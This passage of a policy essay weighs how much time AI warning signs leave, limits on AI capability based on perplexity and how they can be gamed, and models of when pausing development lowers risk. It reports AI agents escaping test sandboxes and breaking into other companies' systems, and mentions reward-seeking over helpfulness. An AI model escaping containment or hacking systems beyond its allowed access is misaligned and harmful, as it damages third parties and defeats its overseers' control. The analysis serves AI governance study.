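Both pairs of claims could be true. Slow adoption would delay the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe without changing its direction, and competition could make adoption faster than it was for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when an AI needs somebody's permission to gain power, and weaker for hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hugging Face hadn't adopted those agents or given them access.

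### How much time a warning gives

An incident like that could be a useful warning if it happens well before AI becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If an ability doubles every d months, and an alarm sounds when it has reached a fraction a of the dangerous level, the time left is

d × log₂(1/a)

If the alarm sounds at a tenth of the dangerous level and the ability doubles every four months, the remaining 3.3 doublings take about 13 months. The table shows how this time varies with the pace of progress and the level at which the alarm sounds.

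| Alarm sounds at | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the dangerous level | 80 months | 27 months | 13 months |
| A tenth | 40 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| Half | 12 months | 4 months | 2 months |

A steady acceleration would shorten these times. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, 13 months would become about 12. A sudden change in the growth rate would matter more. If the doubling time fell from four months to two just after the alarm, less than seven months would remain. Evaluators could also misjudge the dangerous level. If it is half as high as they think, they have one less doubling, or four fewer months, to respond.

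Governments can't use all of the remaining time either. They have to agree on what the warning means, write or apply a rule, and make developers obey it. If that takes a year, a 13-month warning leaves one month to spare, and a warning at half the dangerous level comes eight months too late.

The events of 2026 are an early test of whether warnings lead to action. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some work on its most advanced models after the break-in at Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. OpenAI later said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

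Regulators moved more slowly. Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers such testing, because the Act exempts research.

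The warnings did produce action, which supports the gradualist hope more than a pessimist might have expected. OpenAI gave up some of its lead after failures that fell far short of a catastrophe. But its pause was temporary, and it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. The Commission will have taken about four months to open a formal investigation after the August break-in, long enough for one full doubling in the example above. An investigation also doesn't limit what a company may build.

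### A limit on how far AI may go

Developers could agree on limits before the next warning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should not exceed human ability by more than an agreed amount, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers, they argued, should also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind.

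Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It is e^L, where L is the training loss, so lower is better. Pachocki had proposed it the week before and published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this would help competitors see where the company stood.

Loss is a smooth measure that companies can predict with scaling laws before training a model, so regulators could use it to apply a limit before a dangerous model exists.

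However, the proposal lacks most of the details that a working limit would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

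Even a measure that has improved smoothly can change pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If a regulator had set a threshold that looked two years away at the earlier pace, developers would have reached it in less than three and a half months at the later pace.

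Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

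That stage can make a large difference. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the extra time to find better training methods. More reinforcement learning might strengthen models' tendency to pursue high scores instead of helping people, which worries Christiano.

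Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. A company could build an excellent model that never used the letter Z. The model would give every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think auditors would catch anything so obvious but might miss subtler tricks.

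Larsen and colleagues are more worried about an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies discover during a slowdown but don't use. If a company later broke the agreement, or the limit rose, AI could quickly return to roughly its original path. An overhang could therefore turn smooth progress into the jump that gradualists hope to avoid. Larsen and colleagues also think existing models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher without any improvement in perplexity.

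They still support the proposal because delay gives people more time, even if some catching up follows, and because improving a weak shared standard would be easier than creating one from nothing. Their reasoning seems right as long as nobody mistakes a limit on perplexity for a limit on AI. They would prefer to also restrict the development of better training methods.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting some harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up AI, because companies would have an incentive to relabel what they do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI research from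 becoming a fully self-improving loop.

Yudkowsky and Soares would stop much sooner than Altman and Brockman, whose plan assumes that people can recognise when safeguards are no longer adequate. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands AI well enough to identify the last safe step. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This limit doesn't require measuring intelligence, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can audit a model's perplexity.

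If the dangerous level is many doublings away, stopping now would give up years of useful AI that might have been safe. If it is only one or two doublings away, waiting for a clearer warning sign could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares consider waiting too long the much worse mistake because nobody could correct it. Their argument for stopping early doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, but it does assume that the dangerous level is hard to locate. The disputes over perplexity make that assumption more plausible.

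### When delay lowers the risk

Stopping or slowing down isn't automatically safer, because AI that already exists can cause harm while people wait. Gan's model separates this danger from the danger of building something new. The chance of catastrophe per month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from using AI at its present level, k is the danger added by each unit of progress, and S is the amount of safety knowledge. If developers halve their speed, they spend twice as many months at each level, so the danger h lasts twice as long. The total danger from k stays the same, because AI still passes through every level. But researchers have more time to increase S, which reduces both dangers. Whether the longer exposure or the added safety knowledge has the larger effect "decides whether delay saves risk", according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

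Gan's example takes its main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the example, a year of safety research cuts all later danger by about 64 percent.

If developers paused for a year at the start, the later chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 39 percent, ignoring any growth in computing power during the pause. The pause would lower the total risk unless existing AI had more than about a 7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the pause would lower the total risk only if that monthly chance stayed below about 1 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only add risk in this model.

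That makes the productivity of safety research the most important unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same two kinds of danger, acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity in these units. The model can't show that a pause would help, but it implies that anyone who opposes one must believe that existing AI is already very dangerous, that researchers would learn little during a pause, or that the benefits lost to a pause are worth the extra risk.

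In Gan's example, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the range of ability, which AI crosses in the last three months if development runs at full speed. It would be best to learn as much as possible about safety before then. An early pause is relatively safe but helps only if researchers can learn the right lessons from weaker AI. A later pause would let them study AI more like the dangerous kind, but the AI left in use would be more dangerous.

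Gan estimates an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if a leading country and its follower both race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 percent if both do. These figures assume that the first country to finish makes the whole world safe, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent with this assumption and 79 percent without it.

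An agreement to pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a country that secretly resumed research could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would have less time to detect the violation, and better monitoring would cost more. With Gan's illustrative values, the cost of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of cooperation after about 19 months. Halving that cost would extend this to about 32 months, which is still shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

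Gan also finds that a follower six months behind the leader, with the same computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Close competition may stop any one country from dominating the rest, but it also makes it harder for all of them to slow down.
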